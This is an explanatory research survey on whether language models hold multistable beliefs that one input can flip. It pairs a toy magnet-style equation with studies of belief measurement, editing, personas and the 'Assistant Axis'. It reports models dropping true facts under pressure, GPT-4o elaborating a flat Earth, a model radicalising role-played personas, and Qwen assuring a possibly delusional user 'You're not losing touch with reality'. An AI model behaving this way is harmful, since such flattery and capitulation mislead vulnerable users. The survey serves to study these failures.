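# Multistable belief states in language models and the single inputs that flip them

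## What it would mean for a model's beliefs to be multistable

A system is multistable when it can rest in more than one lasting state under the same outside conditions, so that its current state depends on its history. A light switch, for example, springs back after a gentle touch, but a slightly firmer touch flips it, and it stays flipped. In ecology, *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) defines multiple stable states as distinct configurations of an ecosystem under identical environmental conditions. In physics, *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (Mungan, Clément and colleagues, 2025) explains how a glassy solid retains a memory of past deformation through multistability and hysteresis, in which a new state outlasts the push that caused it. In psychology, *The polarization within and across individuals*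 (2020) applies the same mathematics to opinions. It treats one person's attitude as a network of interacting elements and approximates it with a curve that allows sudden jumps.

The beliefs of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might be multistable. If they supported one another well enough, two opposed sets of beliefs could each be stable, and one more sentence in a conversation might switch the model from one set to the other. "Belief" here means what a model treats as true, as shown by its answers, choices or internal workings. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

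### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token, including its instructions, the user's messages, any documents and its own earlier replies.

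*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model produces each token. The model turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers inside the layers are called activations. A mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions into the final one, so the last list can reflect the whole context. From that list the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy example about customer support, the context is "refund order please" and there are four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The program then picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls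 how random the draw is. At 0.5 the most likely token's probability rises to 87 per cent, at 2 it falls to 45 per cent, and at zero the program always picks that token. The chosen token joins the context, and the computation runs again for the next one.

A model with the same weights and the same context computes the same next-token probabilities every time. Chance enters only when a token is sampled from them. Each sampled token then becomes part of the context, so a chance draw early in a reply can affect everything after it.

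Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt can end differently through sampling or rounding alone, so an experimenter has to know how often that happens before attributing a change to a particular input. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers gave Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The responses differed because the server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* still described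 the same problem in November 2026.

### Three ways to measure a belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask the model whether a claim is true or how probable the claim is. Researchers can also give the model a task whose best action depends on the claim and observe which action it chooses. A third method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as truth from the model's activations, and examine its output.

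These measures often agree, and they agree better in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely the key fact was, and thirteen asked for a decision that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single number to each case to represent the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the fitted number's predictive power.

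Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent to those in the other versions. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a medical decision in another. If the stated probability reflected all the information a model was using, adding its decision to that probability should not improve a forecast of the patient's true condition. Adding the decision did improve the forecast, so the decisions drew on information that the stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

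The gap can be far wider with internal measures. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026), whose experiments include small models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, describes a model that answered "yes" every time it judged whether a conclusion followed logically, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin between the model's final scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.887. Most of the information therefore reached the final scores and was lost only when the program turned them into a word.

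Whether a probe's reading or the model's answer counts as its "belief" depends on what one wants to predict, so it would be a mistake to assume that the probe shows the real belief and the answer a false one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes with measures based on the model's output and finds that they score similarly on ordinary questions. On questions built around common misconceptions, where the model confidently asserts the misconception, probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and output measures 0.44 to 0.64. On the paper's interpretation, the output reflects what the model believes, while the probe picks up what is correct because it learned from correct labels.

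So a flip in one measure need not be a flip in the others. If the probability of "yes" slips from 51 to 49 per cent, the favoured answer reverses even though the probability has barely changed. Experiments that record only the final word will therefore show sudden flips whether or not the probabilities shift suddenly, so it is safer to record probabilities or log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a claim's probability to that of its negation).

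Measuring the total shift in a model's beliefs has a similar weakness, because the same total could come from gradual drift or from a jump between two stable states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured answers and behaviour as conversations grew longer. They report total shifts of 54.7 per cent in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion, and 27.2 per cent in Grok 4's on political issues after it had read texts from the opposing side.

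### A group of beliefs with two stable states

A small equation makes the difference exact:

m = tanh(k·m + h)

Here m is the average stance of a group of related beliefs, from −1 (the model rejects them all) to +1 (it accepts them all). The number k measures how strongly the beliefs support one another, and h is the outside evidence, positive if it favours acceptance. The function tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and +1. The equation describes a group in which each belief depends partly on the evidence and partly on the group's average. It comes from the physics of magnets, where atoms tend to line up with one another, and *Toward Understanding of the Social Hysteresis* uses the closely related Ising model to study how people's either-or decisions can persist.

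We can find where the group settles by computing the right-hand side for some starting stance, putting the result back in, and repeating until the number stops changing. With k = 1.5 and no evidence (h = 0), a stance that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and settles at about 0.86. One that starts at −0.10 falls in the same way to about −0.86. A stance of exactly 0 also solves the equation, but any small deviation from it grows. The group therefore has two stable states, and no outside evidence favours either. If a stance of 0 means a probability of one half, then 0.86 corresponds to about 93 per cent, and all of that confidence comes from the beliefs' support for one another.

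With k = 0.8, the same starting value of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08, then 0.06, and keeps falling toward zero. The beliefs still support one another, but too weakly to sustain a stance without evidence, so neutrality is the only stable state.

In this example, evidence arrives in increments of 0.05, and the first group starts in its lower state. The table shows the stance after each increment is added and after each is removed.

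| Total evidence h | k = 1.5, adding pushes | k = 1.5, withdrawing them | k = 0.8, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | +0.86 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.83 | +0.88 | +0.23 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | +0.89 | +0.39 |
| 0.15 | −0.75 | +0.91 | +0.50 |
| 0.20 | −0.65 | +0.92 | +0.58 |
| 0.25 | +0.93 | +0.93 | +0.64 |

At k = 1.5, the first four pushes barely change the group's stance. The fourth moves it by about 0.10, but the fifth, which is no larger, moves it by about 1.58. This is because the lower state exists only while h is below about 0.21, and the fifth push takes h past that point. When all five pushes are removed, the group stays at +0.86, even though no evidence now favours that stance. It returns to the lower state only once h falls below about −0.21, which takes ten pushes of the same size in the other direction, counting from the flip. At k = 0.8, removing a push exactly reverses the change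 it caused.

The threshold is also lower than the firmness of the old stance suggests. Evidence of 0.21 would move an isolated, undecided belief from 50 per cent to only about 60. Here it flips a group of beliefs that stood at 93 per cent on the other side, because it only has to push the group to the point where the beliefs' mutual support starts to favour the new stance.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reached the same equation from an unrelated engineering problem, the way some models divide work among their component networks. Kiselev proved that there is one stable state when k is below 1 and that a pair appears when k is above it. In the symbols used here, both states exist while h lies between −H and +H, where

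H = √(k(k − 1)) − arcosh √k

and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. For k = 1.5 this gives 0.21, and for k = 2 it gives 0.53, so stronger mutual support makes a state harder to dislodge in either direction. One can picture a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Evidence tilts the ground, one valley grows shallower, and at the threshold it vanishes and the ball rolls into the other.

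The picture also suggests that a disturbance can cause a flip by pushing the ball over the ridge, without changing the ground. At h = 0 the ridge is at neutrality, 0.86 away from the resting stance. At h = 0.20 the group rests at −0.65 and the ridge has moved to about −0.50, so a disturbance of 0.15 is enough. The group still looks firmly opposed from outside because its stance has softened by only about a quarter, but the disturbance needed to flip it has shrunk by more than four fifths.

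This toy model is useful for showing what to look for, but it is not realistic. It gives every belief in the group the same influence on every other, which no real set of beliefs would have, and nobody has a value of k for a language model that could go directly into the formula.

### Four tests

The equation yields four things that an experiment on a language model can check.

1. Linked beliefs move together. Evidence about one claim should shift others that it never mentions, because each belief leans on the average of the group.
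2. The same conditions allow two distinct outcomes. Runs that end with the same outside evidence should collect in two separate clusters with little between them, and which cluster a run joins should depend on its history, or on chance at an early point.
3. The change is out of proportion to the last input. A push that did little when it came early should do a great deal when it comes at the threshold.
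4. The new state survives when the experimenter removes or cancels the input that caused it.

Ecologists arrived at similar tests after years of dispute over lakes and woodlands. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) accept four kinds of experimental result as conclusive: different thresholds for switching to another state and switching back, failure to recover after a disturbance, different end states from different starting points, and different end states among identically treated copies. All four bear on the second and fourth items of the list above. Mutual support is not enough, because the combined influences in a system may still pull it back to one state. The group with k = 0.8, for example, has linked beliefs but only one resting place.

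An abrupt change does not make a system multistable either, which matters for language models because abrupt changes are easy to find in them. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) distinguish systems that respond smoothly to changing conditions, systems that respond sharply near a critical level, and systems that have more than one stable state over a range of conditions. A doorbell responds sharply. It is silent under a light press, rings at full volume under a slightly harder one, and stops when released. A light switch has two stable states, so it stays in position after the finger is removed.

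The equation can also produce a doorbell, meaning a steep response with only one stable stance at each level of h. When k = 0.95, just below the critical value, raising h from −0.05 to +0.05 moves the stance from about −0.42 to +0.42, so a small piece of evidence reverses the group's position. Removing that evidence returns the stance along the same path. This is true whenever k is below 1, however steep the response becomes. A steep threshold can therefore easily pass the test of disproportion, but it always fails the test of removal.

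Experiments in ecology give some reason for caution about what to expect in language models. Of the 35 that Schröder and colleagues reviewed, 13 demonstrated alternative stable states, 8 showed that none existed, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they stopped too soon. Alternative stable states appeared in 10 of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments and 3 of the 9 conclusive field experiments.

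### Where a memory of the past could lie

Applying the removal test to a language model takes some care. A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it is given the same context, whatever conversations came before, so any memory it shows of how it came to a belief must lie in the text it rereads. Commercial services work this way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for programmers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the whole conversation again with each request. The programmer can even include replies the model never wrote. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server store the conversation for a short while, but this changes only who keeps the text.

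One might object that this rules out multistability from the start. Two runs with different transcripts have different contexts, so how can they be under the same conditions? The answer turns on what counts as outside. Schröder and colleagues define a system's environment as whatever influences the system without being influenced by it, and anything that the system affects in turn is part of the system. By that rule a fixed script of user messages and documents is outside, and the model's own replies are inside. The thing that might be multistable is then the loop of model and transcript, in which replies express a stance and the model reads them before it replies again. In terms of the equation, the script supplies h, and the earlier replies carry m. (A live user who reacts to the model would be inside the loop as well, which is a good reason to use scripts.)

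There is some evidence that a model's own text can carry a belief forward in this way. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. The reasoning text that preceded the question accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, even though the case stayed the same. This doesn't show that the models had two stable states, since answers can vary with the reasoning text without falling into two clusters.

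The loop also affects how an experimenter should remove the input. Suppose a user's message tips a model into a new view and the model then writes several replies that express it. Deleting the message and everything after it restores the old context, and therefore the old probabilities, whether or not the model is multistable. Leaving the message in place is also uninformative, because the evidence is still there and a model with a plain threshold would keep the new answer too. An informative experiment deletes the message but keeps the replies that followed, or adds an opposing message that is equally strong when tried in a fresh conversation. It should then run for several more replies, in case the model returns to its old view slowly.

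Some assistants save text notes outside the conversation and bring them into later ones, but an experimenter can read or delete these notes. Other systems in 2026 learn during use, so the assumption of fixed weights may not hold for them. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys methods that write information back into a model's parameters or other internal stores as it runs. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, presents a method that updates a subset of the weights while the model processes text. An input to such a system could cause a change that editing the transcript would not undo, so an experimenter would also have to reset the weights before concluding anything from a belief that lasted.

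## Whether a model's beliefs are linked to one another

The first of the four tests is whether linked beliefs change together. This test applies only if a model has beliefs in some useful sense, and researchers disagree about when that is true.

On a common pragmatic view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whether a model has a belief then becomes an empirical question, and the answer can come in degrees. According to the paper, this approach is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

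Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that having beliefs takes more than successful prediction. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because they break norms that apply to them, from a toaster, which is arational because no norms of rationality apply to it. Which of these a model resembles depends, on their account, on its training. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef. A model trained only to predict text is meant to match its data, so its internal states serve their function even when the text they help to predict is false. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new function, and they may then count as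 beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge as a weak point that human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

Once a model's states aim at truth, coherence norms apply to them. A logical norm forbids believing both a claim and its negation. A probabilistic norm requires credences, or strengths of belief, to obey the rules of probability, so that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce argued for the second norm on grounds of accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances of these credences from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The model scores 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, so the coherent pair is more accurate whether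 the claim is true or false.

For a language model, Hofweber and colleagues define credence from the probabilities of its possible replies to the question whether a claim is true:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model assigns 60 per cent probability to ways of saying yes, 20 per cent to ways of saying no and 20 per cent to evasions, its credence is 0.75. This definition measures only the belief a model expresses in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lied.

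Coherence allows multistability, because two opposed sets of beliefs can be equally coherent. Someone might believe that a witness is honest and the suspect guilty, or that the witness is lying and the suspect innocent. But the existence of a coherence norm doesn't show that anything inside a model enforces it. Models also learn from text full of contradictions, which works against coherence. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), by some of the same researchers, studied this using partly artificial training data. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of incoherence in the data, and that current methods of changing a model's beliefs fell far short of ideal probabilistic reasoning.

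### One belief behind many answers

The best evidence for the pragmatic view comes from the kidney disease, Werewolf and forecasting tasks, in which Smolin and Wilder found that one fitted number per case predicted most of a strong model's answers. Some of the decisions came in three equivalent versions. The model was either told to act if the probability exceeded a third, told that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model of behaviour to two of these versions and predicted the third, and did the same with the three subject areas. In both tests, predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models and deteriorated much more for weaker ones. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

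Separate runs of a model share part of this belief. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from the answers that followed one piece of reasoning, then used it to predict the answers that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case. The predictions usually had some success, but they were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. So the weights alone seem to determine part of the belief.

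However, all sixteen questions about a case depended on the same fact. The study shows that a strong model's answers can express a single belief about that fact, but it doesn't test whether a belief about one fact affects a belief about another.

### Changing one belief and checking the rest

A more direct test is to alter one belief and see whether others change. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They first checked whether the models' answers respected simple implications. When a model correctly accepted a premise such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it also correctly judged the implied claim, that a viper has a brain, 85.6 per cent of the time. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models made this kind of reverse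 inference only 16.5 per cent of the time.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights to reverse one answer at a time and recorded which other answers changed. Among 10,444 factual claims, they found 1.88 million links where changing one answer changed another, about 1.7 per cent of all possible links. Every claim had at least one link, and some edits changed hundreds of other answers. The researchers could see no reason why particular claims were connected and described the pattern as essentially random. When changing A changed B, and changing B changed C, changing A also changed C in only about two thirds of cases, and in about a quarter of cases in a second set of claims.

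*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes a side effect of this kind, in which editing one fact can alter a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts because the facts' internal representations lie close together. Two answers can therefore change together even if neither supports the other. A change that followed the meaning of the beliefs would be better evidence that one supports another.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this sort in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and how they explain events. They trained ten models, of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday situations. Each training set expressed one of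 six beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. The models then answered a clinician-written questionnaire on topics the training had not covered, such as rules for living, ways of coping and explanations of events. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief.

Before training, the models chose the reply matching a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Training on neutral replies to the same situations did not reproduce the effect. A general shift toward gloom or cheerfulness explained part of the increase, but predictions were more accurate when they also included which belief the model had learned. The exception was that models trained on the belief that they were unlovable moved further toward "worthless" than toward "unlovable".

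The change also affected behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested three of the models on factual questions that the "incapable" and "capable" versions both answered correctly when they had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was added as an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. The training data contained no such questions. The ten models included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, so links of this kind are not confined to old or very small systems.

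But the answers may have shifted together because of a common source, without supporting one another. Training could strengthen one general disposition that affects answers throughout the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues favour an explanation of this type, and they reproduced part of the shift by adding a single vector to an untrained model's activations. They also found that the learned belief was largely independent of the situation in the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the shift disappeared once they adjusted for how likely each reply had become under a neutral prompt, and what remained no longer favoured the trained belief. The experiment did not include contrary evidence, so it can't show whether links between the answers would make them more resistant to it.

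### How firmly other beliefs hold a belief in place

A belief can be strong on its own and still be vulnerable to something else that the model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separate these two properties. They define the graded stability of a believed claim P as

γ(P) = the share of other claims x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

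Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the level of support at which a claim counts as a belief. The claims a model does not reject include those on which it suspends judgement.

Dies and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. As an invented example, suppose both beliefs have a probability of 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, and the model does not reject the claims that Oslo is in Sweden, Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru. The belief about Paris stays above 0.6 given any of the four other claims, so its stability is 1. The belief about Oslo drops to 0.3 given that Oslo is in Sweden but stays above 0.6 given any of the other three, so its stability is 0.75.

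Dies and colleagues measured this in real models by training probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, and applying similar probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P". They tested twelve models, released between February 2024 and March 2025, on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. The strength of a belief predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The remaining variation was similar across models, which tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs. This similarity might reflect how the beliefs relate to one another, but Dies and colleagues note that it could also arise because all the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of probe.

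They also tested whether the probabilities of P, of x and of P given x were coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could have produced all three. In every model and subject area, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs passed this test exactly, but the probabilities were typically close to coherent. Adjustments of about 1.5 percentage points per probability would have been enough for city locations, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions.

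Near-coherence is weaker evidence of linked beliefs than it may seem. Most pairs of claims about city locations are unrelated, so learning where Lima is should not change the probability of a claim about where Surat is. A probe that ignored x would also be nearly coherent when the model firmly accepted x.

In a separate experiment, Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar strength but different stability, asked the models whether each was true, and then challenged the answer three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the difference was typically only one to three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. This is modest evidence that other beliefs help determine how easily a belief moves.

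Stability in this sense concerns what could undermine a belief. A belief also has what philosophers call centrality, which is how much else would have to change if it were false. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) borrows this idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web with some near the middle and others at the edge. A belief can be certain without being central. Many people are certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would disrupt far more of what they believe. If a model's beliefs formed such a web, one would expect the model to give up something less central in order to keep arithmetic.

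Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models first conceded an abstract point, such as that their confidence was only a product of training data, and then treated that concession as a reason to doubt specific facts. Even models from February 2026 eventually withdrew facts in this way, although some of them resisted pressure that had worked on models from October 2025. The experiment did not compare these facts with unimportant ones, so centrality may still give some protection.

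A reversal did affect related claims. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it explained that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon, and that the sun arcs overhead like a lamp. The model may have adopted a new set of beliefs, or it may only have been telling a story that fit an agreed premise, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Spillover in a role-playing model

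Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, looked for spillover between beliefs during a conversation. They used Llama 3.1 8B to play 3,309 personas, each based on a respondent to the 2024 US General Social Survey. A second copy of the model played an influencer, which talked to each persona until it identified a belief the persona considered important, then tried to make that belief more extreme over a 30-turn conversation.

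Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would commit, and whether it would join a violent protest or go to war for the belief. They left these exchanges out of the conversation history to keep them from affecting later turns.

Seckin and colleagues asked the same questions about two other beliefs, one related to the important belief being targeted and one that the persona cared little about. Responses about the related belief rose along with those about the targeted belief, while responses about the unimportant one stayed comparatively low and stable. They read this as a sign of interconnected beliefs.

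The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly. The persona had supplied the related belief when asked for one that would "naturally follow" from the important belief, and some of the resulting pairs are close to paraphrases. One persona's important belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. The unimportant belief was the one the persona liked least from a list of ten trivial opinions, such as that violets are more appealing than roses, so few personas would go to war over it whatever had happened earlier in the conversation.

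A model that became more positive about everything on the same subject would produce the same results. A stronger test would compare the related belief with one that is equally important to the persona but on a different subject. It would also include a belief that follows from the targeted one but doesn't share its vocabulary.

Role-play is another difficulty, since a model can write an increasingly passionate character without changing what it treats as true outside the role. The questions also measured how strongly the persona was committed to a belief, and that commitment can grow without the persona considering the belief more probable. Seckin and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3 8B and again found that the influencer could radicalise the persona, but they did not repeat the spillover test.

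### Whether a claim fits what the model already accepts

If beliefs are linked, a model should adopt a new claim more readily when the claim fits its existing beliefs. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They gave each model forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted each one. They calculated the probability of adoption from the model's scores for the words "adopt" and "decline", and defined the threshold as the number of peers at which this probability reached one half.

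Background information moved the threshold in the expected direction. Qwen needed relatively few peers to accept 22°C under normal conditions, but substantially more after reading that Boston was having a record heat wave or a cold snap. Similarly, news of gridlock lowered the threshold for forecasts of a long commute and raised it for forecasts of a short one. The threshold also depended on the source. Three experts were enough for a plausible temperature forecast to be accepted, but more than nine people were needed if they were known for spreading rumours.

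Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, the reliability of the source and the persona's disposition all act through a single quantity, the coherence of the new claim with prior beliefs. As evidence, they report that one dimension accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in Qwen's thresholds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested only three levels of plausibility, so their analysis could find at most three dimensions.

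The prompts also explain much of the result. They instructed the standard persona to weigh its peers' views and to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless the claim was clearly false. The heat wave came from the prompt too, so the experiment shows that the models combined pieces of text sensibly, but not that beliefs acquired in training have the same effect. A system without mutually supporting beliefs would behave the same way, since a report that it is 40°C in Boston is good reason to doubt a forecast of 22°C.

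A model may fail to connect one belief to another during training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a Llama model that rated many documents as highly likely to be machine-generated but still updated its beliefs when trained on them.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also report hysteresis, but in groups of 30 agents that responded to one another's views. Agents in such a group can sustain an agreement even if no single agent has two stable states.

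### Influence in both directions

There is fairly good evidence, then, that changing some of a model's beliefs can change others in ways that follow their meaning. Multistability requires something further, which is that the influence runs in a loop. Two beliefs are enough to show why. Let a and b be their stances, again between −1 and +1, with no outside evidence for either:

a = tanh(p·b)

b = tanh(q·a)

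Here b influences a with strength p, and a influences b with strength q. Near neutrality, a small stance in a produces a stance about q times as large in b, which produces one about p × q times the original in a. If p × q is greater than 1, the stance grows and the pair has two stable states; otherwise, the stance dies away.

A strong link in one direction is therefore not enough. If q is 3 but p is only 0.2, the product is 0.6, and neutrality is the only stable state. A common source isn't enough either. If a third factor drives both beliefs and neither affects it, the beliefs will move together and return together when that factor returns.

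None of these experiments measures influence in both directions and combines the two. In the old models that Hase and colleagues tested, answers followed implications well in one direction and poorly in the other, which suggests that measuring both matters. A suitable experiment would give a model evidence about one belief and record the change in the log-odds of a second, then do the reverse in a fresh conversation. The wording would have to vary enough to rule out the possibility that the model was only responding to shared vocabulary.

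Testing beliefs in pairs could still miss multistability in a larger group. Suppose each of twenty beliefs influences every other with a strength of 0.08. If the model fully accepted one belief, its confidence in another that it was undecided about would rise from 50 per cent to about 54, which an experimenter could easily overlook. But each belief is influenced by nineteen others, with a total strength of 1.52, which is enough to give the group two stable states. An experiment would have to shift many related beliefs at once to detect the two states.

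## Personas as groups of beliefs that change together

A large group of a model's beliefs might change together because the model associates them with the same kind of speaker. On this hypothesis, text that suggests a certain kind of speaker makes the model more likely to express all the views such a speaker would hold, including views on subjects the text never mentions. Researchers call the character a model plays, with its views and manner, a persona.

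### How training could produce characters

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. How a passage continues depends on who wrote it, so a model predicts better if it can infer what kind of author wrote the text. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a version of Llama 3.1 405B with only pretraining recognised the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article newer than the model.

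Authors' opinions also tend to come in groups. Suppose that authors are split evenly between two camps. Members of the first camp hold each of two opinions with a probability of 0.9, and members of the second with a probability of 0.1. Before reading anything, a good predictor gives each opinion a probability of 0.5. An author who expresses the first opinion has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first camp, so the probability of the second opinion rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if the two opinions have no logical connection.

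*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to chatbots. To continue a story or forum argument well, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Developers make a chatbot by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's lines. They then use further training, called post-training, to reinforce the replies they prefer, such as helpful and accurate ones. On this account, post-training refines the Assistant character and makes it the default, but the model can still produce other characters.

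The account also predicts how a model will generalise from new training examples. Each example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said in the same reply that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failing. They may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any odd behaviour could be described as a failed attempt to portray a character.

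A persona would be a common source of many beliefs, so it would need feedback to produce two stable states. A conversation can supply that feedback, because the persona shapes the model's reply and the model then infers who is speaking partly from its own words. If this loop were strong enough, it could sustain either of two personas.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for personas in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bard, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. For each role that the model played well enough, they averaged its activations over the replies to get one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Just 4 to 19 directions in that space, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the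 points.

The direction along which the roles varied most was very similar in all three models. Roles such as bard and ghost were toward one end, and roles such as consultant and reviewer were toward the other, close to the model's default character. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in the default character minus the average activation across all the roles. A model's position on this axis indicates how much it is behaving like its usual assistant.

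Steering a model along the axis changed its behaviour. When researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a Chinese laboratory had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

To see whether ordinary conversations have similar effects, the researchers had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to move it away from the Assistant end, while practical questions and well-defined tasks kept it close. In one conversation, when a user who believed they were uncovering a new theory of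 AI sentience mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Lu and colleagues could limit this movement with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

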